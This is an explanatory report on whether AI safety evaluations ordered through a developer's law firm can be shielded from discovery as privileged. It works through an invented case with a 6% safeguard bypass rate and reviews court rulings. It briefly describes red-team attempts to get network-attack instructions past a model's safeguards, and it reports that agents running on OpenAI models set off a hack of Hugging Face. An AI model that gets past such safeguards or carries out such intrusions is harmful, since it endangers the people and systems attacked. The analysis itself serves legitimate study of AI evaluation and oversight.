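# AI safety evaluations commissioned under legal privilege and the disclosure of adverse findings

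## The people, documents and legal terms involved

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, usually before release, and often pay outside organisations to do part of the testing. Sometimes the developer's law firm hires them. A developer that orders a test through its lawyers may be able to withhold the results from people who sue it, under a legal protection called privilege, and it may try to withhold them from regulators and the public too. Developers have little reason to claim privilege over good results, so the disputes are mostly about bad ones, and concern what the tests found, who wrote it down and who may read it.

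### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation tests an AI model, or the safeguards around it, for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Evaluators typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network. Others look for bad conduct, such as lying or taking actions that nobody asked for. Evaluators also test the developer's safeguards. A developer may train a model to refuse certain requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. The evaluator then acts as an attacker and counts how often a forbidden answer still gets through.

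*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual order of work. The developer measures the model's abilities, adds safeguards if the model crosses a danger threshold, and then checks whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. Failures along the way are normal. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before the decision on release. Outside evaluators mostly join at this late stage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that third-party evaluations have largely tested models through external interfaces before deployment, which reveals little about the developer's internal systems.

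### Why developers hire outsiders

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an outside evaluator can check the developer's own tests, study the same question with different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "self-confirmation" as another benefit, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) expects external reviewers to counter confirmation bias and conflicted incentives. Political pressure has since become a further motive. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document pledging, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

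An outside assessor may still depend on the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes "second-party contractors" from true third parties, which are valuable partly because they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. Much of what is called external assessment falls between the two. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier research on audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes veto publication of a negative result. Here, "evaluator" means any outside person or organisation that carries out an evaluation, even one that depends on the developer, and "auditor" means someone who carries out an audit required by law.

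### Who wants the results

People suing the developer have the strongest interest in adverse findings. If a model helps somebody commit a crime and the victim sues, the case may depend on what the developer knew about the weakness and what it did about it. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, point out that red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its failures) leaves a considerable paper trail when done properly, which opposing lawyers may search for proof that the company knew of a flaw and failed to act. They add that this gives companies a reason not to write things down.

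Regulators want evaluation results to check a developer's claims and order repairs. Investors want them because a serious safety problem can delay a product or bring lawsuits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating over what evaluators could publish while AI companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock-market listings.

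Customers, such as a hospital or bank that builds a service on a developer's model, carry part of the risk but rarely have the developer's technical information, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The wider public mostly depends on what developers choose to report. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' reporting was weak in areas where negative findings could bring reputational or regulatory risk. The study covered topics such as privacy, labour and environmental impact, so it is only indirect evidence about tests for catastrophic misuse, but developers seem to have much the same incentive there.

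### A constructed case

All the later sections use the following invented case. Developer D is preparing to release a model. D has built safeguards to stop the model from giving users working instructions for attacks on computer networks, and D's safety policy allows at most 2% of an evaluator's attempts to get past them. D's law firm, L, hires an evaluator, E, to test the unreleased model. In the engagement letter, L tells E that the work will help L give D legal advice. E makes 300 attempts and 18 succeed, a rate of 6%, which is three times the limit.

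Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If the true rate were 2% and the attempts were independent, 300 attempts would produce six successes on average, and fewer than one in 20,000 such sets of attempts would produce 18 or more.

The work leaves four items behind:

- the raw test logs, with every prompt, every response and every score;
- E's report, which explains the method, gives the 6% figure and offers E's view of why the safeguards failed;
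- L's advice memo to D, which draws on the report to assess D's legal exposure;
- a short public summary of the testing, which D publishes.

Later sections cover whether a court can make D hand over each item, whether E may publish it, and whether D must show it to a regulator. The arrangement is realistic. In *AI legal red teaming*, the law firm DLA Piper describes a year of such work for clients, and Eichen and colleagues advise companies that use non-lawyer testers to have outside counsel retain the testers, with a letter much like L's.

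### What counts as an adverse finding

An adverse finding is a result suggesting that a model or safeguard is less safe than the developer has claimed or than its own limits allow. E's 6% qualifies because it exceeds D's limit, regardless of what D has told the public. If D had also advertised that its safeguards stop 99% of attacks, the result would qualify on that ground too.

One weakness of the definition is that both standards come from the developer. A company that promises nothing and sets no limits can hardly receive an adverse finding, however alarming the test results. An outside standard would be better, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the US states and the federal government have not yet settled or harmonised the criteria. A court or regulator can at least hold the developer to its own words.

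Some results are harder to classify. Suppose E had run out of time after 50 attempts, two of which succeeded. That 4% rate is double the limit, but safeguards with a true failure rate of 2% would let through two or more attempts in about a quarter of such runs, so the result is inconclusive rather than adverse.

Ignoring inconclusive results would reward developers for giving evaluators too little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, got four business days with an OpenAI model before release, while the voluntary standard behind its disclosure says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Kalkar and colleagues would treat a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence as a valid outcome, so that a company gains nothing by withholding access. Under that approach, E would record that it could not tell whether the safeguards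 met the limit, and D could not honestly announce that outside testing had confirmed they did.

Now suppose that D repairs the safeguards before release, E repeats all 300 attempts, and only three succeed. The new result, 1%, is within the limit. The old one remains an adverse finding, because a finding describes the version that the evaluator tested, and the repair created a different version. D did what a responsible developer should do, and no customer ever used the weaker version. The repair is relevant to how serious the finding is and whether D responded properly, but it does not change what E found. The first result is also worth keeping on file because the retest alone is weaker proof of a successful repair than it looks. Safeguards with a true failure rate of 2% would let through three or fewer of 300 attempts about one time in seven.

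In the last hard case, the developer thinks the evaluator measured the result badly. The developer may well be right, since the Frontier Model Forum says that repeating an evaluation often exposes errors in the original set-up, biased scoring, or a model's sensitivity to small changes in wording. If D shows that 13 of E's 18 "successes" contained nothing an attacker could use, five remain, or 1.7%, and the corrected result is no longer adverse. If D merely objects, the finding stands with the objection beside it, because otherwise a developer could erase any bad result by disagreeing with it. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which a separate expert panel examines the dispute and anything the panel cannot resolve stays visible in the record.

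D might instead accept the count but dispute what follows from it, arguing that E's testers were experts and ordinary criminals would do worse. Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that an evaluation can be valid without supporting a broader claim about the real world. That is a good reason not to announce that 6% of criminals will succeed, but D's own limit still applies because D set it for an evaluator's attempts.

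### Discovery and the two legal protections

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents that are not legally protected. The federal rule, as reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, covers "any nonprivileged matter" that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Disclosure is the default, so a party that wants to withhold a relevant document as privileged must claim that protection.

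Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made to obtain or give legal advice. The holder of the privilege may generally refuse to disclose these communications to an opponent and may prevent their use in court, according to a treatise for lawyers from the Practising Law Institute (PLI). The Federal Rules of Evidence, as printed in Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012), define work-product protection as covering material that a party or its lawyers prepare for trial or because they expect litigation. A court can override this protection if the other side shows enough need. The next two sections set out the tests for whether either protection would cover E's logs or report.

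### Privilege, contracts and trade secrets

News reports and company statements often describe an evaluation only as "confidential". The word can refer to three different barriers to disclosure, and whether a finding will ever become public depends on which of them applies.

Privilege can keep material from a court. It binds the court and the opposing party, but D, as the client, can waive it. A judge can also rule that it never applied or that D has lost it. Privilege does not stop D from publishing the material.

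A contract can stop an evaluator from publishing. It binds E, which agreed to it, and D can lift the restriction by consenting, either directly or through L. Excerpts that OpenAI has released from its agreements class the evaluator's own work product as OpenAI's confidential information and require written approval before any publication. Such terms do not bind a court, and one excerpt expressly permits disclosures required by law or court order, so long as the evaluator tries to limit them and lets the other party take part in the proceeding. If a clause like this were the only protection for E's logs, a plaintiff could get them through discovery.

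Trade secrets and security concerns can justify redactions, which remove particular passages from a document that others may otherwise read. A trade-secret claim binds people who received the information in confidence, and its owner can end the claim by publishing the information. A court can also order disclosure, often to only a few named people. Some redactions are clearly sensible. For example, attackers could use E's 18 successful prompts if the list were published. But a person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge the risk.

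In 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated, and OpenAI redacted their report, removing nonpublic information. The investigators said that they had also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. Such a note is called a redaction statement, and without one readers cannot tell a harmless deletion from a damaging one. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers have only a narrow right to redact and that evaluators say whether the redactions are material to their conclusions.

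More than one barrier can cover the same document. D could allow E to publish its report but still black out the successful prompts. Publication would risk any privilege over the report, and perhaps over related documents, because disclosure to outsiders can destroy the protection. Eichen and colleagues therefore advise companies to release nothing from a privileged test, or as little as possible. A developer that follows their advice will also want a contract that bars its evaluator from disclosing the findings.

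## When a lawyer's involvement makes an evaluation privileged

A developer's evaluation does not become privileged just because a lawyer hired the evaluator. If someone sues the developer and asks for the evaluator's report, the developer must provide a privilege log listing the author, recipients, date and subject of each document it withholds, as the lawyer Phil Favro explains in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*. The plaintiff learns from the log that the evaluator tested the model, when it reported, and who at the developer received the results. If the plaintiff disputes an entry, the judge may read the document in private before ruling.

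### The elements, applied to an evaluation

In February 2026, a New York federal judge identified three elements of attorney-client privilege in *United States v. Heppner*, a case about a defendant's exchanges with an AI chatbot: a communication between client and lawyer, confidentiality, and a legal purpose. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* reports that a document must meet all three, and that it must be both intended to be confidential and actually kept confidential.

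L's advice memo is privileged because it is a lawyer's confidential advice to a client. The public summary is not privileged, because D published it. It is harder to determine whether E's report and the test logs are privileged.

The form of a communication hardly matters. Strassberg and Spillane, partners at the law firm Goodwin, list conversations, emails and text messages as examples, and a test report that E sends to L qualifies just as well. The logs are harder to classify as communications. Software writes them while the test runs to record what the model did, so they are more like laboratory readings than messages to a lawyer. D's best reply is that E produced the logs only because L asked for them.

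Confidentiality depends on how the developer, its lawyer and the evaluator behave. The developer must keep the report within a small group, and the evaluator must not circulate it. If the evaluator reserves the right to publish its findings, as an independent one might wish to, it is difficult for the developer to argue that anyone meant to keep them confidential.

That leaves two problems. E is neither the client nor the lawyer, and its report is useful for things other than legal advice. Even if D overcomes both, the privilege will not cover everything E found.

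### Why the privilege does not cover facts

The leading decision on how privilege applies to companies is the US Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976, accountants discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's general counsel sent a questionnaire to all the company's foreign managers, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and about 33 other people. The tax authorities demanded the answers and the interview notes. An appeals court held that the privilege covered only what senior managers had told the lawyers, because only those managers could act for the company on legal advice.

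The Supreme Court rejected that limit. It reasoned that a lawyer needs facts before giving advice, and that junior employees often have those facts and can also get the company into serious legal trouble. By the same reasoning, what D's engineers tell L about the safeguards can be privileged, even if the engineers are junior.

The appeals court had feared that a wider privilege would create a "zone of silence" around companies. The justices answered that the privilege protects what a client tells its lawyer but leaves the underlying facts open to discovery. A client cannot refuse to disclose a fact merely because it also told its lawyer. The government could still question Upjohn's employees, and had already interviewed about 25 of them, so it was no worse off than if they had never spoken to Thomas. Getting the lawyers' files would have been more convenient, but the justices did not think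 convenience outweighed the privilege.

A plaintiff who cannot get E's report can therefore still ask D's engineers, under oath, whether users can extract attack instructions from the model. Eichen and colleagues go further, arguing that opposing lawyers can ask about weaknesses that an employee learned of only from a privileged report. That reading of the rule is reasonable, but *Upjohn* does not quite establish it. Upjohn's managers knew about their dealings before any lawyer asked, whereas the 6% figure exists only because L ordered a test. D's lawyers could plausibly object to being asked what E found, but they would have much more trouble objecting to a question about whether the safeguards work.

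The plaintiff could also repeat the test, if D has kept that version of the model and the court orders access to it. If the true failure rate is 6%, a new set of 300 attempts would almost certainly exceed D's 2% limit again, because fewer than one set in a hundred would produce six or fewer successes. But a repeat two years later cannot show what D knew on the day of release. To prove that D ignored a known danger, the plaintiff may find the date and recipients of E's report more useful than the percentage in it.

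### The expert whom the lawyer hires

Sharing a privileged communication with an outsider normally destroys the privilege. The exception that might cover E comes from a tax case, *United States v. Kovel* (1961). Louis Kovel, an accountant at a law firm, refused to answer a grand jury's questions about a client's finances, and a trial judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. The appeals court overturned the sentence. Judge Friendly, writing for the court, compared accounting to a foreign language. If a client and a lawyer need an interpreter to understand each other, the interpreter's presence should not destroy the privilege, and the same goes for an accountant who explains a complicated tax story to the lawyer.

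Friendly limited this privilege to clients who are seeking the lawyer's advice. If the client really wants accounting work, or the accountant's own advice, there is no privilege, even if the lawyer introduced the client to the accountant.

The limit divides E's report into two parts. L probably cannot tell from a test log whether a given answer would help a real attacker, so E is doing what Kovel did when it explains this to L. The report also gives E's view of why the safeguards failed. That is technical advice, which D's engineers will want for repairing the safeguards and which D would have found just as useful if no lawyer had been involved.

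A later case from the same court is worse for D. In 1989 an investment banker named Ackert put a proposal to the film company Paramount, and Paramount's tax lawyer spoke to him about it. New York Legal Ethics' *Second Circuit Rejects Privilege Claim for Conversation with Investment Banker* recounts that a magistrate judge thought the conversations would be privileged if the lawyer was gathering information in order to advise Paramount. The appeals court disagreed, because Ackert had supplied information that Paramount did not have rather than interpreting what Paramount had told its lawyer.

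E's 6% is also information that D did not have. On a strict reading, the *Kovel* rule covers E's explanations of D's safeguards to L, but not its discovery of how often they fail. D can answer that Ackert worked for a bank with something to sell, while E works for L and studies D's own product, and that a lawyer advising on a safeguard has to find out whether it works. Eichen and colleagues are fairly optimistic, noting that courts have protected outside work where a lawyer needed it to understand technical matters. But courts have narrowed *Kovel* repeatedly since 1961, and an evaluator hired mainly to measure something is very different from an interpreter.

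### Documents with a legal and a business purpose

Even if the evaluator counts as the lawyer's helper, the developer must show that the report was made to help it obtain legal advice. Most evaluations also help the developer fix defects and decide on release, and US appeals courts disagree about how much of a report's purpose must be legal.

The more generous test comes from *In re Kellogg Brown & Root*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decided in 2014. A former employee accused the company, a military contractor, of defrauding the government, and asked for the records of its internal investigation. The trial judge ordered the company to hand them over, reasoning that government rules and company policy required such investigations, so the company would have carried one out even if it had wanted no legal advice. The appeals court reversed, asking only whether obtaining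 legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation. It held that a regulatory requirement to investigate did not defeat the privilege. The privilege also applied even though non-lawyers had conducted many of the interviews, because they were working for the lawyers.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applied a stricter test in *In re Grand Jury* (2021). A grand jury wanted documents from a law firm that had both advised a client on tax and prepared the client's tax returns. The court treated a communication as privileged if its primary purpose was legal advice, but not if it was preparing a tax return. The judges saw some merit in the Washington court's approach but thought it would change the result only in close cases, where the legal purpose was about as important as the other one. They did not think this case was close, so they left open whether an equal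 legal purpose would be enough.

The Supreme Court agreed to settle the question, heard argument in January 2023, and dismissed the case two weeks later without deciding it, so the disagreement remains.

Suppose D wanted three things from E's report: L's advice on whether D could truthfully tell customers that its safeguards met the limit, a basis for deciding on release, and a list of defects to repair. A judge following the Washington court could protect the report because getting legal advice was a real and significant purpose, even though the other two purposes were also significant. A judge following the Ninth Circuit would have to decide which purpose was primary. D would probably lose its privilege claim there if the report described a method, gave a failure rate and explained the failure, because that looks like engineering. D's chances would improve if L had framed the questions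 and E had answered them in terms of what D had promised and to whom.

Privilege rules also vary by state. Someone injured in an attack would often sue under state law, and a federal court hearing that claim would apply the state's privilege rules. Eichen and colleagues describe the basic principles as generally consistent across states, but the details differ. California courts, for example, look at the dominant purpose of the relationship between lawyer and client instead of the purpose of each document, which could help a developer whose law firm does ordinary legal work for it.

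### How courts have treated tests of AI systems

When Eichen and colleagues wrote their guidance, no court had ruled directly on whether AI red teaming is privileged. Two federal rulings have since addressed closely related questions and reached opposite conclusions.

Authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York. They asked for, among other documents, a spreadsheet that was in effect a small evaluation. In it, OpenAI employees had described and evaluated prompts to a ChatGPT model and the model's responses, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. OpenAI argued that its in-house lawyers had directed the work to help with copyright compliance, and that the spreadsheet contained requests for legal advice.

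On October 1, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the claim. By Favro's account, the spreadsheet bore no label marking it as privileged or even confidential, and it contained no comments from in-house lawyers. Two entries suggested contacting a lawyer, which was not enough. Favro sums up the ruling by calling the spreadsheet a business document, which the lawyers' part in its creation did not make privileged. (In February 2026 Stein, in *Opinion & Order*, overturned one of Wang's decisions against OpenAI, but that was a separate order about waiver.)

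The same October order dealt with messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, including a channel that OpenAI had set up at its general counsel's direction for seeking and giving legal advice. The judge refused to treat the whole channel as privileged and reviewed it message by message. She ordered OpenAI to hand over most of the disputed messages about technical problems and "model safety and training", but protected passages that recorded actual legal advice. A judge could treat E's report the same way, protecting a paragraph that answers L's legal question and releasing the pages around it.

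The ruling that favours developers came in a California case against Workday, which sells hiring software. Job applicants are suing over an AI screening system that they say discriminates by race, age and disability, and they asked for the data, code and results of Workday's own bias tests. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she did so because Workday's lawyers had curated the data, the tests were run for legal advice rather than business purposes, and Workday had not submitted the data to any regulator.

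The applicants had relied on *Upjohn*, arguing that test data are facts. The Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) records that Workday had already answered this argument a year earlier, saying that its lawyers had to curate the data. Beeler accepted a version of that answer. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, she drew on a 2004 decision from Georgia, which held that raw data are not privileged but that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can reveal the lawyer's thinking. Workday was claiming privilege over what its lawyers had made of the raw information about applicants, not over the information itself.

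Favro, in *AI Governance*, calls the result striking and attributes the difference between the two rulings to how involved the lawyers were. Workday's lawyers had guided the tests and selected the material, whereas OpenAI's had little or no influence on the spreadsheet.

The answer for E's logs then depends on who designed the 300 attempts. If L's lawyers chose the kinds of attack to test because each raised a particular question of liability, the logs reflect L's thinking and D can cite the Workday ruling. D is closer to OpenAI's position if E used its standard set of attacks and L merely signed the letter, because the logs then reflect E's thinking. The second situation seems more likely, since most evaluators have their own methods and would probably resist letting a law firm design their tests.

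The Workday ruling also has a weakness, because every test involves selecting something. If a lawyer's part in the selection also protects the results, a company could turn almost any measurement into a privileged communication, leaving little of the distinction between facts and communications. Houston Harbaugh notes that the ruling does not bind other courts. District Judge Rita Lin upheld it in June 2026, but she reviewed only whether the magistrate judge had made a clear error or misapplied the law.

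### What law firms advise

Law firms in effect advise clients to build the evidence for privilege before the test begins. Eichen and colleagues recommend that outside counsel hire the testers, direct their work, and record how counsel relied on the findings. The report should connect each finding to a legal consequence. Favro would also label the document "Privileged" and include a sentence explaining its purpose at the time it is written, because a judge may find later explanations contrived.

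Eichen and colleagues also advise developers to run evaluations on two separate tracks, as the retailer Target did when it investigated a theft of customer data. Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another under outside counsel. In the litigation that followed, the court treated the lawyers' investigation as privileged because Target had kept the two apart. Under this approach, an AI developer's engineers would run ordinary performance tests while its lawyers ran a separate test for legal risk, preferably with different staff and a different vendor.

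*Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), a DLA Piper white paper, describes one way lawyers can lead a test. The lawyers list the areas of law that apply to a product and write prompts meant to provoke unlawful or risky answers. They score each answer from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical risk). A second AI model generates thousands of variations on the prompts that worked, and another model, trained on the lawyers' scores, grades the responses. The lawyers check a sample of those grades. Their judgement shapes both the prompts and the results, much as it did at Workday.

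Such a test is meant to find liability, though, and a model can be dangerous in ways that no particular law addresses. Eichen and colleagues warn that privilege is harder to claim for general testing with no defined legal context. It should therefore be easiest to claim for tests of bias or copyright infringement, where a specific law applies, and harder for a test of whether a model helps people attack computer networks. D can make privilege easier to claim for the network test by asking L about a specific promise to customers or theory of negligence.

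The advice to restrict circulation has the most obvious downside for safety. Eichen and colleagues would limit the findings to employees whose duties relate to the legal risks, keep that group as small as possible, and track who receives copies. Workday did something similar. But the people who can repair a safeguard are engineers, and there may be many of them.

### Hard cases

Suppose D's safety policy requires an outside evaluation before every release, and E's is the only one. D would have needed the test even if it had never wanted legal advice. That would not defeat the privilege claim under the Washington court's test, since Kellogg Brown & Root's rules also required its investigation, but it would seriously weaken the claim under a primary-purpose test. D uses E's figure to check whether the model meets its 2% limit and to decide on release. That is a routine business decision, so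 the claim should fail under the primary-purpose test. D could instead follow the advice on separate tracks and commission one test for its policy and another for L. The policy test would then be open to discovery, and if it used similar attacks, it would probably reveal the same weakness.

Suppose L forwards E's report to the engineer in charge of the safeguards. Sharing it inside the company does not automatically destroy the privilege. The Supreme Court observed that legal advice often matters most to the employees who have to carry it out, so L can tell the engineer that D should not release the model until she has fixed it, and can give her enough information to understand why. But she will also use the report to make the repairs. If it goes to her whole team as well and becomes the basis for their work, it starts to look like an ordinary engineering document. L would do better to keep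 the report and send her only the 18 successful prompts, accepting that a plaintiff may obtain her copy of the list.

Copying a lawyer on an engineer's message does much less to make it privileged. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025) quotes Judge Wang on a Slack discussion among OpenAI staff about deleting a pirated library. Lawyers were in the channel, but the only thing any of them did there was change its name, and most of the messages didn't ask for legal advice. In TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law*, the attorney David Patariu points out that the first privilege claims to fail will be those for messages with no lawyer as sender or main recipient.

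Finally, suppose that L hires E, receives the report and never uses it. The report may still be privileged, because privilege depends on why people communicated, and a client's request for legal advice is privileged even if the lawyer never answers. D might have cancelled the release the next day, leaving L with nothing to advise on. But if D went ahead, and L passed the report to the safety team without writing a word about it, a judge could reasonably conclude that the engagement letter was a formality and that D had wanted E's advice all along, which the *Kovel* rule does not protect. L's memo therefore gives D both legal advice and evidence that D was seeking it.

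### How common the practice is

The evidence that AI developers commission evaluations under privilege is mainly lawyers' advice on how to do it and DLA Piper's account of work for its own clients. Court records add a discrimination dispute involving Workday, which tested hiring software for bias, and a copyright dispute in which OpenAI, a leading developer, claimed privilege over an internal evaluation of its model's outputs and lost. Neither dispute shows how often developers order tests for dangerous abilities through their lawyers. If such an arrangement worked as intended, the only visible sign of it might be a line in a privilege log.

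## Evaluations prepared for litigation

A developer that cannot establish attorney-client privilege may still claim work-product protection, which covers an evaluator's work more easily. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure protects documents prepared "in anticipation of litigation or for trial" by or for a party or its representative, and it counts a consultant as a representative. The evaluator therefore does not have to act as the lawyer's interpreter, as it would under the *Kovel* rule. But the developer must connect the evaluator's report to an actual or expected lawsuit, which is hard to do for a test conducted before release.

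### What the rule protects

Work-product protection goes back to *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), in which the Supreme Court held that lawyers need to gather facts and plan a case without needless interference from the other side. To override the protection, an opponent must show that it has a "substantial need" for the material and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship.

Even then, the court must protect the lawyer's mental impressions, conclusions, opinions and legal theories. Lawyers call this opinion work product, and the rest fact work product. If L wrote notes on which of E's attacks would hurt D most in front of a jury, those notes would be opinion work product. The test logs look much more like fact work product. E's view of why the safeguards failed is harder to classify. The rule also protects the opinions of a party's "other representative", but only opinions about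 the litigation, and an engineering diagnosis probably isn't one.

Most federal appeals courts decide whether a document was prepared for litigation by asking whether it exists "because of" litigation. *In re Experian Data Breach Litigation* (Judge Guilford, 2017) sets out the version that applies in California. Litigation need not be the main motive, but the document qualifies only if the company would not have created it "in substantially similar form" without the prospect of a lawsuit. The party claiming protection has to prove this.

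Other courts are stricter. Federal courts in Virginia ask whether litigation was the "driving force" behind the document, and whether litigation was a real likelihood at the time or a mere possibility. Federal courts in Pennsylvania have required that helping with litigation be the document's "primary motivating purpose".

### Whether a routine evaluation can qualify

An ordinary pre-release evaluation should fail all of these tests. The Virginia courts look for a claim that follows "an actual event or series of events", and none has occurred when E makes its 300 attempts, because no customer has used the model and nobody has suffered an attack. D may well expect a lawsuit one day, but a company can expect that about almost any product.

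The requirement about form is a second obstacle, because D needs much the same test anyway to check the model against its 2% limit. The committee that revised the federal rule in 1970 made a similar point in its notes, which exclude from protection material that a company assembles in the ordinary course of business or because of public requirements unrelated to litigation. A developer that tests because a statute requires it would therefore also have trouble claiming protection.

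Large developers are almost always being sued, but a lawsuit supports work-product protection for a test only if the two are related. A copyright suit, for example, is no reason to measure how often a model gives instructions for attacking computer networks. Even a relevant suit would not protect a test that the developer runs before every release anyway. Work-product protection is realistic when a specific claim, such as a suit over an earlier model with the same safeguards, leads lawyers to order a test that the developer would not otherwise have run.

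### What courts have done with reports on data breaches

The closest comparison tested in court is the report a company commissions after hackers steal its data. The company's law firm hires a security firm, which finds out how the hackers got in and often recommends repairs. Customers sue and ask for the report. Like an AI evaluation, the report is a technical document that engineers need as much as lawyers do.

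A hacked company has a better claim than D, though, because the harmful event has already happened and lawsuits usually follow quickly. Even so, the law firm McGuireWoods (2021) observed that only a handful of companies had succeeded in protecting their breach investigations. The table summarizes five of the leading cases.

| Company and year of ruling | Earlier contract with the same security firm | Who received the findings | Separate non-legal investigation | Protected? |
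|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 2015 | Not discussed | Lawyers and a task force set up to inform them | Yes, with a report that the plaintiffs received | Mostly |
| Experian, 2017 | Earlier work on a separate matter | Outside and in-house lawyers, and a client's lawyers in redacted form | Not discussed in detail | Yes |
| Capital One, 2020 | Yes, for the same services | Lawyers, the board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant | A short internal report | No |
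| Clark Hill, 2021 | None mentioned | Lawyers, some managers and IT staff, and the FBI | Claimed but not proved | No |
| Rutter's, 2021 | Not discussed | The company itself | Not discussed | No |

Capital One lost mainly because of its earlier contract. The bank had kept the security firm Mandiant on retainer since 2015 and classed the retainer as a "business critical" expense. After confirming a breach in July 2019, it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which signed a new agreement with Mandiant. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, the new agreement covered the same services on the same payment terms but made Mandiant report to the lawyers. When the retainer ran out, the bank paid Mandiant from its cybersecurity budget and later relabelled the payments as legal expenses.

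Nobody disputed that Capital One expected lawsuits. The bank argued that without the prospect of lawsuits, Mandiant would have written a very different report, focused on repairs. Judge Anthony Trenga found no evidence of that in two nearly identical contracts, and in June 2020 he upheld a magistrate judge's order to produce the report. He treated the report's wide circulation as evidence of why the bank had wanted it. The bank complained that companies would now have to give up their usual security firm or bring in an unfamiliar one during an emergency. Trenga answered that they could use a different firm, team or scope of work.

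Hackers obtained confidential information about Guo Wengui, a client of the law firm Clark Hill, and he sued the firm. Clark Hill tried to show that its usual security vendor, eSentire, had investigated for business purposes, while its outside lawyers had hired a second firm, Duff & Phelps, solely to help them give legal advice.

Judge Boasberg (2021), in *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al*, found little support for this account. Clark Hill had no findings to show him from eSentire, whose recorded work ended at about the time Duff & Phelps arrived. The firm had also weakened its own case by swearing, to avoid answering Guo's questions about the attack, that its understanding of what happened came "solely" from its outside lawyers and their consultants. If that was true, there had been no other investigation. Boasberg read the Duff & Phelps report in private and found pages of advice on improving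 security, which he thought the firm would have needed with or without a lawsuit. He also rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege, because Clark Hill had really wanted cybersecurity expertise.

D could make the same mistake. If it refused to answer questions about its safeguards on the ground that everything it knew about them came from E, it would be admitting that E's test was the only one it had.

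Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, received two security alerts on May 29, 2019. It hired a law firm that day, and the firm hired the investigator Kroll the next day. The stated purpose of Kroll's contract was to determine whether anyone had compromised sensitive data and, if so, how much. Magistrate Judge Karoline Mehalchick of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania reasoned in *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021) that a company could not have believed litigation would result if it did not yet know whether a breach had occurred.

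The company's vice president of technology, who had signed the contract, further weakened the company's position by testifying that he had not been contemplating lawsuits and that Kroll would have done the work regardless. He later declared that the report would have looked substantially different without the threat of litigation or the duty to notify customers, but this did not help because notifying customers is not litigation.

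Mehalchick's first argument is a serious problem for AI developers. An evaluator looks for weaknesses that nobody has confirmed, so on her reasoning the developer cannot expect a lawsuit over them when it orders the test. The argument seems too strong as a general rule, since a company can have good reason to expect a claim before it knows whether the claim is justified. But it fits D's situation well, because D has no confirmed weakness and faces no claim.

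### The companies that kept their reports

Unlike Clark Hill, Target involved lawsuits already under way and a real second investigation. After the retailer announced its breach, customers filed several class actions. Target then set up a task force to keep its lawyers informed, and its outside lawyers hired a team from Verizon. A different Verizon team investigated for the credit card companies, and the two teams did not discuss the substance of the lawyers' investigation with each other.

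Magistrate Judge Keyes (2015), in *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, read a sample of the disputed emails in private. He accepted that the task force had focused on informing the lawyers rather than repairing the breach, and he protected most of the sample. He ordered Target to hand over its chief executive's updates to the board, which only described the company's business interests. The plaintiffs could not show a substantial need for the protected material because they already had the other Verizon team's report and copies of the affected computer systems, from which they could learn how the breach had happened.

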